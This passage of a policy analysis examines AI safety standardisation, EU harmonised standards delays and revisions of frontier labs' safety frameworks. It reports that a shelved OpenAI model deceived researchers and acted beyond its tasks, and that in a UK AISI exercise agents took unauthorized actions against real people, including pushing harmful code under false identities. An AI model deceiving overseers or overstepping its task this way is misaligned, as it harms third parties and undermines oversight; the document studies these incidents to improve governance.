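The Commission requested these standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). A dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, and the Commission told the European Ombudsman that these officials found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together.

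CEN and CENELEC (2025) responded that October with what they called exceptional measures, intended to make the standards available by the end of 2026. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. If countries approved a draft at the enquiry stage, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without a final vote.

Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS. Countries can still reject a bad draft at the enquiry, but if they approve it, any comments they make then have to wait for the next version. A committee could therefore publish a standard with faults it already knows about, and companies that followed it would still get the legal benefit once the Commission accepted it.

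Even so, the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for standalone high-risk systems by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the standards were missing. The rules for AI built into products such as machinery now apply from 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) lists the drafts on risk management and cybersecurity as still in public consultation in July.

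The Commission announced the Official Journal reference for the first harmonised standard on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). That standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, and the others were still unfinished that month. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that several might not arrive until April 2027 and that the Commission is drafting guidelines in case they are late again.

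Outsiders can't easily see who is writing these standards. JTC 21's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them, and under the committee's code of conduct, participants may not reveal each other's affiliations without consent. In a 2025 survey by the committee's inclusiveness group, more than half of the experts were independent or came from civil society, public authorities or academia. The independent experts could include consultants with industry clients, so the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory wants consultants to name the clients they represent.

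The group complained to the European Ombudsman. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, the Ombudsman found no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to press standards organizations for more openness.

Four organizations representing small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions have special rights. According to CEN and CENELEC (2026), they can join any working group and submit formal opinions that every voter sees, but they attend the committee only as observers. EU grants cover most of their costs. The consumer group gets about €1.37 million a year and the trade union group €366,000 for all their standards work, not just AI.

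### Is anyone writing standards for general-purpose models?

JTC 21 has no official mandate to work on frontier models. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models and was pointing developers to the EU Code instead. Developers who follow the Code therefore still can't get the presumption of conformity.

The Code's text would have to be rewritten before it could become a harmonised standard. The Commission's checklist calls for requirements clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and for reproducible tests that show compliance objectively. A duty to make safeguards "sufficiently robust" would probably meet neither condition. The drafters would have to replace it with something measurable, which is difficult when there is no agreed method.

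Existing international standards may not help either. The Commission considered ISO/IEC 42001 for the Act's quality management duty but ruled it unsuitable, partly because the standard's concept of risk differs from the Act's.

SC 42 had published 44 standards and was developing 48 more by July 2026, according to *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. The most relevant projects are guidance on risks in generative AI, a series on testing AI, and a common format for reporting incidents. A frontier developer could use parts of all three, but none of the major projects on the data sheet is specifically about severe risks from frontier models.

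China has moved faster on generative AI, though its standards mainly address content. In February 2024 its cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued safety requirements for public chatbots, and a national standard based on them took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document required a service to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 or more test questions. Most of the risks it listed concerned matters such as banned political content, discrimination and privacy. The 90% threshold is easy to check, but a 10% failure rate would be far too high for requests about biological weapons.

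### Faster routes

NIST has tried to save time by writing "zero drafts", preliminary texts that a standards organization can take up. NIST publishes an outline, collects comments from anyone interested and passes the resulting draft to a formal committee. One zero-draft project covers AI testing and evaluation.

In its September 2025 comments on the outline, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) asked for a separate appendix on advanced general-purpose AI. It gave the example of a program that looks for pneumonia in X-rays. A drafter can specify how to test such a program much more easily than a general-purpose model, because the program's inputs, outputs and likely mistakes are well understood. The Forum also wanted NIST to send the text to SC 42 and to say more about involving biologists and other specialists in tests.

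These suggestions are sensible, but the Forum's request for more on "marginal risk" warrants more caution, because the choice of baseline affects whether the Forum's own members can release their models.

Starting from a zero draft can reduce the time it takes to write a standard, but it doesn't shorten the voting. Some civil society participants told Roberts and Ziosi that commenting on such drafts was no substitute for full participation, since others still decide what to do with the comments.

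The international network of government institutes avoided the voting. Its ten members, including the US and UK institutes but no Chinese one, discussed best practices in San Diego in December 2025, according to NIST (2026). The finished guidance is dated 24 July 2026, less than eight months later, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). The network also saved time by building on a draft NIST had already written.

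NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) is guidance for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. An evaluator comparing Halden-3 with a rival model on biology questions, for example, should grade both models' answers in the same way, but can use different prompts if the aim is to find the most each model can do. If another model does the grading, the evaluator should check a sample of its scores against human judgments. Evaluators who adjust their prompts between runs should record each change and its effect on the results.

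This is useful, practical advice, and it should make results easier to compare. But the network left out most of the tests that matter for severe risks:

| Question about Halden-3 | Kind of test | Covered by the guidance? |
|---|---|---|
| How many biology questions can it answer? | Automated question set | Yes |
| Can it break into a network by itself? | Agent evaluation | No, though many of the practices carry over |
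| Does it help novices do laboratory work? | Human uplift study | No |
| Can users get around its refusals? | Safeguard testing | No |
| Would it deceive its developer? | Propensity evaluation | No |

The guidance also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so two evaluators could follow it carefully, get the same score and disagree about whether the model is dangerous. AISI says the network will turn to agents next.

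### Should formal bodies leave the frontier alone?

Roberts and Ziosi think that standards organizations should mostly stay away from the newest problems. Their argument has five premises:

1. AI changes faster than formal bodies can reach consensus.
2. Formal bodies settle disagreements on technical grounds, so they are badly equipped for disputes about values.
3. Quicker procedures would weaken the scrutiny that makes formal standards trustworthy, and would still be too slow.
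4. Industry groups and government institutes work faster and have more of the technical expertise.
5. Formal bodies are still worth using because governments recognize them, they have a good reputation, and their standards support certification.

They conclude that formal bodies should standardize "trailing-edge" matters, meaning well-established problems and general management processes, and that more agile institutions should write the detailed "leading-edge" specifications. For instance, an ISO standard could require developers to test for a danger and document the results, and a group such as MLCommons, an engineering consortium, could supply the benchmark. A standard for shipping containers doesn't need a separate detailed specification, because it can state the dimensions itself.

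There is strong evidence that standards organizations work slowly, and Europe's experience since the interviews has strengthened it. But this slowness is also a reason to start early. The first reference appeared in the Official Journal 41 months after the Commission's request. At that pace, a request for general-purpose model standards in January 2027 would produce its first result in June 2030. If the Commission waits for testing methods to settle before making the request, developers will then wait several more years for a standard.

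Most frontier AI frameworks combine established practices with leading-edge ones, so a standards committee can begin with the parts that are already fairly settled, without writing a whole framework. For example, incident reporting, the independence of risk officers and access controls for model weights all concern frontier developers, but the basic practices are much older than frontier AI.

Roberts and Ziosi's case study was bias in language models, where values differ a lot between countries. One interviewee pointed out that following an American rule of thumb for fair selection rates would be illegal in Britain. Countries agree more about severe risks, since practically every government wants to prevent a biological attack, but their values can still differ on how small the chance of an attack should be. That decision belongs to elected governments, so these differences are no reason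 to prefer more agile experts to formal bodies.

There is less evidence about whether faster procedures damage quality. ISO and IEC already let outside organizations submit finished specifications for approval, and Roberts and Ziosi worry that companies could use this route to avoid scrutiny. CEN and CENELEC's decision to postpone comments also has a real downside. However, countries approved EN 18286, Europe's first harmonised AI standard, in a normal final vote, so it doesn't show what happens when a committee skips that vote.

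The network's guidance supports the claim that newer institutions are faster, though it was quick partly because the network chose an easy subject. Newer institutions can also be fast and expert without being independent or stable. Frontier developers fund the Frontier Model Forum, and the American institute has stopped publishing its research. A standard that relied on either for its tests could end up with weak tests or none.

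Formal bodies' main advantage is international legitimacy. China and other countries outside the network can vote in SC 42. In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), Kristina Fort rates a small group of like-minded countries high on responsiveness and expertise but low on legitimacy. She considers it best suited to standards that depend on how much risk its members will accept, such as safety thresholds. Such a group would be quicker than asking 45 countries, but people in other countries would bear some of the risk too. International legitimacy also doesn't guarantee acceptance, as the Commission's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 shows.

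On balance, Roberts and Ziosi are right that formal bodies shouldn't write detailed tests for dangerous capabilities. Their argument is less convincing if "trailing-edge" means waiting until a whole subject is settled. INCITS 594 could follow their division of labor by specifying who must do what and when, and leaving the choice of test to a separate document that experts can update quickly.

Whoever controls that document can change what the standard requires. If a standard tells developers to use the latest version of an institute's test, the institute can fix a flaw within weeks, but it can also make the standard stricter or weaker without a vote. In October 2026, the Commission proposed allowing more use of outside technical specifications, under defined conditions and safeguards, as part of a plan to cut the average time to develop a European standard from six years to four. EUbusiness'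 *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal.

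## How do companies revise their own frameworks?

A company can change its own framework much faster than a committee can change a technical standard. Anthropic issued five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between February and July 2026, in about half the time that ISO's comment and voting periods take for a single standard. This speed lets a company quickly fix a rule that doesn't work, but it also lets the company weaken or drop a rule that works well and is about to delay a profitable model.

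### Who approves a change?

Anthropic and OpenAI can each revise their frameworks without an outsider's consent. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, propose changes. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the company's directors. Anthropic must list what changed and publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so it doesn't have to give advance notice. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders.

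The EU Code requires signatories to review their frameworks every 12 months, but Anthropic has often revised its own sooner. It made some changes after staff found a rule awkward to apply, or when models approached a threshold that nobody could interpret with confidence. In April 2026, it clarified two passages because readers had pointed out that they were ambiguous.

Suppose Halden raises its threshold for biological weapons on 1 February 2027, a month before it releases Halden-3. Under the EU Code, it has five business days, until 8 February, to send the AI Office the new version and a changelog explaining how and why it changed the framework. Under SB 53, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so Californians might first read about the change on 3 March, two days after the release. Neither requires Halden to get permission for the change.

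### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

| Version | In force from | Main change | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version | — |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Less frequent tests; general duties replace some fixed numbers | Correction, partly a relaxation |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programs; threshold for AI research split in two | Greater precision |
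| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Relaxation |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No promise to reach a set level of safety regardless of rivals; new reports and public goals | Relaxation, with some new duties |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI research | Greater precision |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | The Trust can request external reviews and approves the reviewers | New duty |
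| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | Greater precision |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Threshold for AI research revised again; fewer staff see unredacted reports; Anthropic must disclose redactions | Mixed |

When Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page, on 2 December, version 3.4 was still the current one.

Anthropic's original policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for instance, the company would have to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

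After a year, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed its rules. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. Version 2.0 of the rules extended the testing interval from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. Anthropic also dropped rules about using 1% of compute for elicitation and keeping a sixfold safety buffer below each threshold. It explained that specific methods go out of date and that nobody could yet calculate the right buffer.

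These changes look mostly like honest corrections. A test that doesn't use ordinary prompting techniques can miss a dangerous ability, so running better tests half as often may well be safer. But the old rule set an exact interval, which is the only reason Anthropic could report being three days late. A duty to match the efforts of likely attackers replaced the 1% rule, and breaches of that duty are much harder to see.

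Version 2.2 is harder to defend. Anthropic had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the attackers that its ASL-3 security had to stop. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders in May 2025, the same month Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic argued that the biological threat depended on large numbers of people having an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. That may be right, but an insider who posted the weights online would also give everyone an unguarded model, and Anthropic could never get the weights back, whereas it could fix a jailbreak. In July 2025, the EU Code required every signatory to plan for insider threats.

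The biggest change came with version 3.0. In its earlier policy, Anthropic had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from a more ambitious list of measures for the whole industry, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for revising its framework. Tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most quick tests, so the company could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that the company supported gave ambiguous results too, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. American politics had turned toward competitiveness, so Anthropic couldn't count on the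 government to make its rivals adopt the same safeguards. Some of the strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve.

Its main argument was that pausing is a collective action problem. If only careful developers pause, careless ones set the pace, and the careful ones lose the ability to do safety research on the best models.

Critics mostly saw a broken promise. PC Gamer reported that the original commitment was "gone", but under the wording it quoted, the safety levels only "implicitly" required a pause in training, so the commitment was never as firm as the headlines suggested. Semafor quoted a board member who preferred more flexible responses rather than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". This is an odd metaphor for defending the change, because Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't act differently if the Sirens changed his mind, as he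 expected they would.

The tests are ambiguous, and METR's trouble deciding whether Anthropic's July models had crossed a threshold is further evidence of this. The argument about collective action explains the timing less well, because it was already true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which careful developers fall behind, had "not yet arisen".

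To Anthropic's credit, it relaxed the commitment openly. It could have kept the old structure and defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It also now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, get outside experts to review some of those reports, and publish a roadmap of safety goals. The public therefore learns more about Anthropic's risks, although it has fewer promises to hold the company to.

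The new policy relies heavily on goals that Anthropic sets and grades itself. One was to build an internal system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as everyone in its bug bounty program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the completion date as 6 October 2026, almost three months before the deadline. This is good progress, but a company that sets and grades its own goals has some incentive to choose ones it expects to meet.

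### A threshold that Anthropic kept redefining

The threshold for automated AI research shows why precision is difficult. Version 3.0 referred to AI doubling the rate of progress, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities. If, in a normal year, developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, the combined improvement is ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

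In version 3.4, Anthropic decided that AI would not cross the threshold by only keeping progress from slowing, because it wants the threshold to identify the start of runaway acceleration. For example, suppose yearly improvement would have slowed to threefold without AI's help, but AI tools keep it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would have been, since two years of threefold improvement make ninefold (3 × 3 = 9), but progress is no faster than before.

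In November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, which weakens any suspicion that it had moved the threshold out of its models' reach. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which the company based this conclusion on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". In a system card dated the day before, Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

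Zinner points out that both statements can be true. The difference still matters because the policy requires external review when a Risk Report has significant redactions and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses this threshold. Outsiders need to know whether the November announcement triggers that requirement or whether it takes effect only with a particular model.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

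OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023) and version 2 on 15 April 2025. In May 2026, it still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to severe risks.

Fortune (2025) reported that before version 2, OpenAI had said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium risk". Under version 2, it can release a model with High capability if its safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. The old rule could also have allowed the release of a very capable model with good safeguards, because the beta version rated the risk that remained after safeguards. Version 2 assesses a model's capabilities and its safeguards separately. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the changes as a sharper focus on specific risks, with stronger requirements and clearer guidance.

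Experts disagreed about OpenAI's revised framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from the website AI Lab Watch, calls the new structure more sensible and welcomes its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it objects that OpenAI doesn't specify how confident it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Both judgments seem right, because a framework can explain much more clearly how tests relate to safeguards without making either stricter.

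OpenAI also narrowed the list of risks it tracks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a risk now has to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't meet these criteria and stopped tracking it. The framework's beta version had included a Critical level for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests.

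In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but argues that this doesn't excuse OpenAI from doing its part. Whatever the merits of OpenAI's reasoning, the change relaxed the framework, because the company gave up limits it had promised to apply. Requiring dangers to be measurable could also cause trouble later, since people often recognize a new danger before they know how to measure it.

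### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. The February version recommended a security level for model weights at each capability threshold and added an approach to models that might deceive their overseers. In September, the company added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. It also extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

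Most of these changes made the framework more precise or broader. The main relaxation came in the February version, where Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, reasoning that some safeguards benefit society much less if only one company uses them.

### What if a rival is less careful?

OpenAI included a similar clause in version 2. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reported that the company may change its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

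There is a reasonable argument for such clauses. Suppose Halden-3 refuses 99% of requests for help with biological weapons, and a rival releases an equally capable model that refuses only half of them. A terrorist can use the rival's model, so Halden's stricter safeguard prevents less harm than before, but it still wrongly refuses legitimate requests from biologists.

But the rival might fix its model within a month, leaving Halden's model the easiest to misuse. A third company with the same kind of clause could then cite Halden as its reason for relaxing, which is the boiling-frog effect again. Halden would also be judging its competitor's model, usually without access to it, and would profit from concluding that the model was dangerous. The AI Office's advice to reserve these clauses for exceptional circumstances is therefore sensible, though each company still decides, at least initially,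 what counts as exceptional.

Anthropic's promises about competitors work differently, because they describe when it would be more careful:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
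| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, and delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of the promises to delay covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. This is probably both the most likely situation and the most dangerous one. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the decision to its executives at the time.

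The policy does make the excuse "our rivals are just as dangerous" harder to use. If that argument is a major reason for going ahead while the industry's overall risk is high, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve the Risk Report. Anthropic also has to explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. Halden could copy this procedure without waiting for new science.

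### How can an outsider tell a correction from a relaxation?

When a company loosens a rule, it will usually call the change a correction, and its executives may sincerely believe that. Outsiders can't know the executives' motives, but they can apply the old and new rules to the same model. Suppose a company called Halden raises the score at which stronger safeguards apply from 55% to 65%, and its model Halden-3 scores 60%. The old rule would have required the stronger safeguards and the new one doesn't, so the change deserves suspicion. If Halden-3 scored 20%, the change would make no difference yet, and Halden would have much less to gain from inventing a reason for it.

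The timing of a revision can also make it look suspicious. Anthropic stopped including sophisticated insiders among the threats its security standard covers in the same month it activated the standard, which looks worse than making the change a year earlier would have. But the timing doesn't prove a bad motive, because a company also learns the most about a rule when it first has to follow it.

The reason for a change should also be about safety, and outsiders should be able to check the evidence for it. "Our rushed tests missed abilities that slower ones found" would be a good reason to test less often, especially if the company published both sets of results. "Our competitors don't do this" is a reason to accept more risk, though it may be true and important, so the company should call the change a relaxation.

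A correction normally replaces the old rule with something at least as protective. When Anthropic lengthened its testing interval, it also set out a plan to track missing elicitation techniques. OpenAI, however, removed persuasion from its framework without setting an equivalent limit elsewhere in it.

Companies could publish marked-up copies of new versions, as Anthropic already does for most of its own, so that readers can see the deleted words. They could also apply stricter rules immediately but delay looser ones until after their next major release. A company would then have to justify loosening a rule on its merits, because the change would come too late to help a model that was about to fail. The delay would need an exception for rules that made a model more dangerous, but such cases should be rare.

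### When did a framework affect a release?

The clearest example is Anthropic's ASL-3 standard. To comply with it, the company developed classifiers, separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous biological and chemical material. It activated the safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025. The main evidence that the policy caused this work is Anthropic's own account, but the timing supports it, because the company had publicly described the planned classifiers seven months before activating them.

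On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The Wall Street Journal reported that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar (2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). These faults were especially serious because OpenAI expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help.

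The case is good evidence that a company can hold back a valuable model without a regulator forcing it to. It is weaker evidence that the published framework works, because the reported faults concern honesty and obedience, while the framework's thresholds concern abilities such as helping to make biological weapons. OpenAI therefore seems to have applied an internal standard that goes beyond those thresholds. Outsiders who don't know what that standard is can't check whether OpenAI's next model meets it. Publishing the standard would let the company prove that it hadn't lowered it.

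On 30 November, Anthropic announced a delay of its own. It postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Chief executive Dario Amodei presented the company's recent safety measures, including the delay, as voluntary (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay.

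Anthropic delayed a model nine months after it dropped its promise to pause if it couldn't implement adequate safeguards. This counts against the view that it dropped the promise because it was unwilling ever to slow down. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and will decide when it ends. Amodei still thinks stopping AI development entirely is neither feasible nor desirable.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. One morning's share price is weak evidence that investors don't always punish caution. Nolan also reports that Amodei wants lawmakers to have developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one, while Anthropic will try a wait of only 14 days on its own.

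### How laws created a second set of documents

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices align with SB 53 and the EU Code. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation, and OpenAI says its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic similarly addresses legal requirements in a Frontier Compliance Framework and keeps the Responsible Scaling Policy for the dangers it considers most important.

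The two kinds of document define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic's policy uses the term for harms such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, while SB 53 includes incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. With separate documents, a company can adjust to a new law without rewriting the policy its engineers use, and regulators get a document that covers what they ask about in the terms they use.

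The split could also weaken enforcement. SB 53 lets California fine a large developer for breaking its published framework. If only the compliance document counts as that framework, a company can put the promises it can most easily keep there and its ambitious ones in a document it can break or revise without a fine. The attorney general could argue that both documents count, but companies might then stop making ambitious promises. California could reduce the uncertainty by requiring each developer to mark which of its published commitments are part of its SB 53 framework.

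Laws can also restore requirements that a company has dropped from its framework. Three months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, the EU Code required signatories to cover the risk of harmful manipulation. OpenAI signed the Code, so it can't remove that duty by revising its own framework again.

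## Should immature standards be adopted and improved through use?

Many of the requirements on frontier developers rest on methods that don't yet work well, so governments have to decide whether to adopt those requirements anyway. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer and co-authored by Marta Ziosi, calls this an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. The report presents California's SB 53 as a partial solution, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, public bodies check it, and lawmakers use what they learn to write better rules.

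This is a version of a more general argument, that governments and companies should adopt standards while they are immature and improve them through use. It has five premises:

1. The faults in a standard show mainly when people use it.
2. Society can survive those faults until someone fixes them.
3. People report the faults to someone who can fix them.
4. Revision keeps pace with the models.
5. Revision makes the standard better.

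The argument depends on all five. If nobody reported faults, for example, quick revision would achieve little. The argument still has some force, because developers won't stop releasing models while they wait for a mature standard. They will follow their own rules in the meantime, and those are immature too.

### A warning that reached only one airline

People who favor learning through use often point to aviation. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner was flying through cloud toward Dulles Airport, near Washington, when a controller cleared it for the approach. The crew thought this meant they could descend to 1,800 feet. The controller assumed they would stay above the terrain until they reached the part of the route where 1,800 feet was safe. The plane hit a mountain in Virginia, and all 92 people aboard died.

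Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. They reported it to United's new internal safety program, which warned United's other pilots. TWA's pilots heard nothing, because the airlines had no system for sharing such reports.

After the crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) clarified how low pilots may fly after such a clearance. In May 1975 it also set up a national program for reporting near misses. But pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in April 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. The FAA agreed to waive penalties for most unintentional violations that pilots reported promptly.

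The case supports the claim that use reveals faults. The clearance was dangerous because pilots and controllers interpreted it differently, and neither side could easily notice this until a plane was in the wrong place. But accident investigators also found that the FAA had known about the confusion for several years, and the rule stayed the same until 92 people had died.

Careful reading can reveal some faults in a standard before anyone uses it. For example, SB 53 doesn't require a developer to report stolen weights unless someone gets hurt. It is much harder to tell from reading how people and models will respond to a rule. Anthropic had to try following its three-month testing schedule to discover that it led to rushed tests. Learning through use therefore makes most sense for testing methods and company procedures. It doesn't justify careless definitions and exemptions, which drafters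 can fix before anyone adopts the text.

### One cycle at the UK's AI Security Institute

AISI went through a full cycle of this kind in 2026, starting with a fault in its own practice. To measure what an attacker could do with a model, it gave its test agents open internet access and switched off some of the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes these settings as common practice in the field. The EU Code pushes developers toward similar settings by requiring testers to try at least as hard as real misusers would.

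In late July, AISI ran a cyber exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to press a real person to approve it, but the person refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

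| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 July | The unauthorized actions begin |
| 28 July | Security staff notice unusual traffic; AISI stops every run within an hour |
| August | AISI publishes its account |
| 1 October | AISI announces new controls and the return of most testing |
| 23 October | AISI publishes an analysis of why the model behaved as it did |

The main lesson was that AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. General network monitoring raised the alarm three days after the actions began, because nobody had built monitoring for the tests themselves. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had also led the agent to believe that it couldn't finish the task within the rules, although agents misbehaved in some runs without this mistake too. Another factor, which the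 law firm Pinsent Masons picks out from AISI's technical report, was that AISI hadn't explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet.

AISI changed its access controls, monitoring and test design in 65 days, with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. That is quick for a public body. AISI also published enough detail for others to copy the changes, which it gave as a reason for describing them.

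The lesson is much harder to find in other organisations' rules. AISI announced the international network's first guidance on testing on 23 July, two days before the trouble began, and that guidance leaves agents for later. The EU Code's text has not changed since July 2025. Its requirement to keep models in sandboxes probably wouldn't have helped, because the agents used internet access that AISI had deliberately given them, and none tried to break out. The best practices that AISI began planning in October could eventually spread the lesson, but they would be voluntary.

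Congress has come closer to acting on a different incident. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing AI to a federal bill after OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. AISI's own report mentions recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, so at least three organizations learned some version of this lesson separately, as organizations in aviation did before 1975.

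AISI's temporary loss of access to new models in September also showed that its position as a place to learn is insecure, since an institute can't learn much about new dangers from old models. On 25 September, while AISI was still rebuilding its tests, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

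### What if the first fault is fatal?

The easiest premise to doubt is that society can survive the faults. Halden can't recall the weights of Halden-3 once thieves have posted them online, and nobody can recall a contagious pathogen. If a weak biology test lets a dangerous model through, the revised test may come too late to prevent the harm.

The best reply is that an immature standard rarely creates the danger. Without the EU Code, Halden could release the same model after worse tests or none. A test that catches two out of five dangerous models is better than no test, unless someone would otherwise have used a better one.

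This reply works when a standard adds a check, but not when it replaces caution. Suppose Halden's board is worried about Halden-3 and would otherwise delay its release for three months. If the model passes an official test, the directors may feel entitled to release it without the delay, and a court may later agree that they took reasonable care. A weak test can therefore make the public less safe, especially if officials present a pass as proof that a model is harmless.

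Drafters can limit this danger by choosing where to experiment. Using a reporting form with the wrong questions for a year would do little harm. A mistake about releasing weights or giving the public a model with dangerous biological abilities could be permanent, so these decisions need wide safety margins from the start, even though the margins will sometimes prove excessive.

### Why learning has to come from near misses

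Even if society survives a disaster, disasters happen too rarely to show whether a rule works. A simple calculation illustrates the problem. Suppose that:

- frontier AI has 50 near misses a year, such as agents attacking real systems without causing serious harm;
- each near miss independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a disaster;
- a new rule either does nothing or halves the number of near misses, and doesn't change the chance that any one of them becomes a disaster.

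These numbers are invented. Without the rule, there would be 50 × 1/1,000 = 0.05 disasters a year, or one every 20 years on average.

| | If the rule does nothing | If the rule works |
|---|---|---|
| Average near misses per year | 50 | 25 |
| Average disasters per year | 0.05 | 0.025 |
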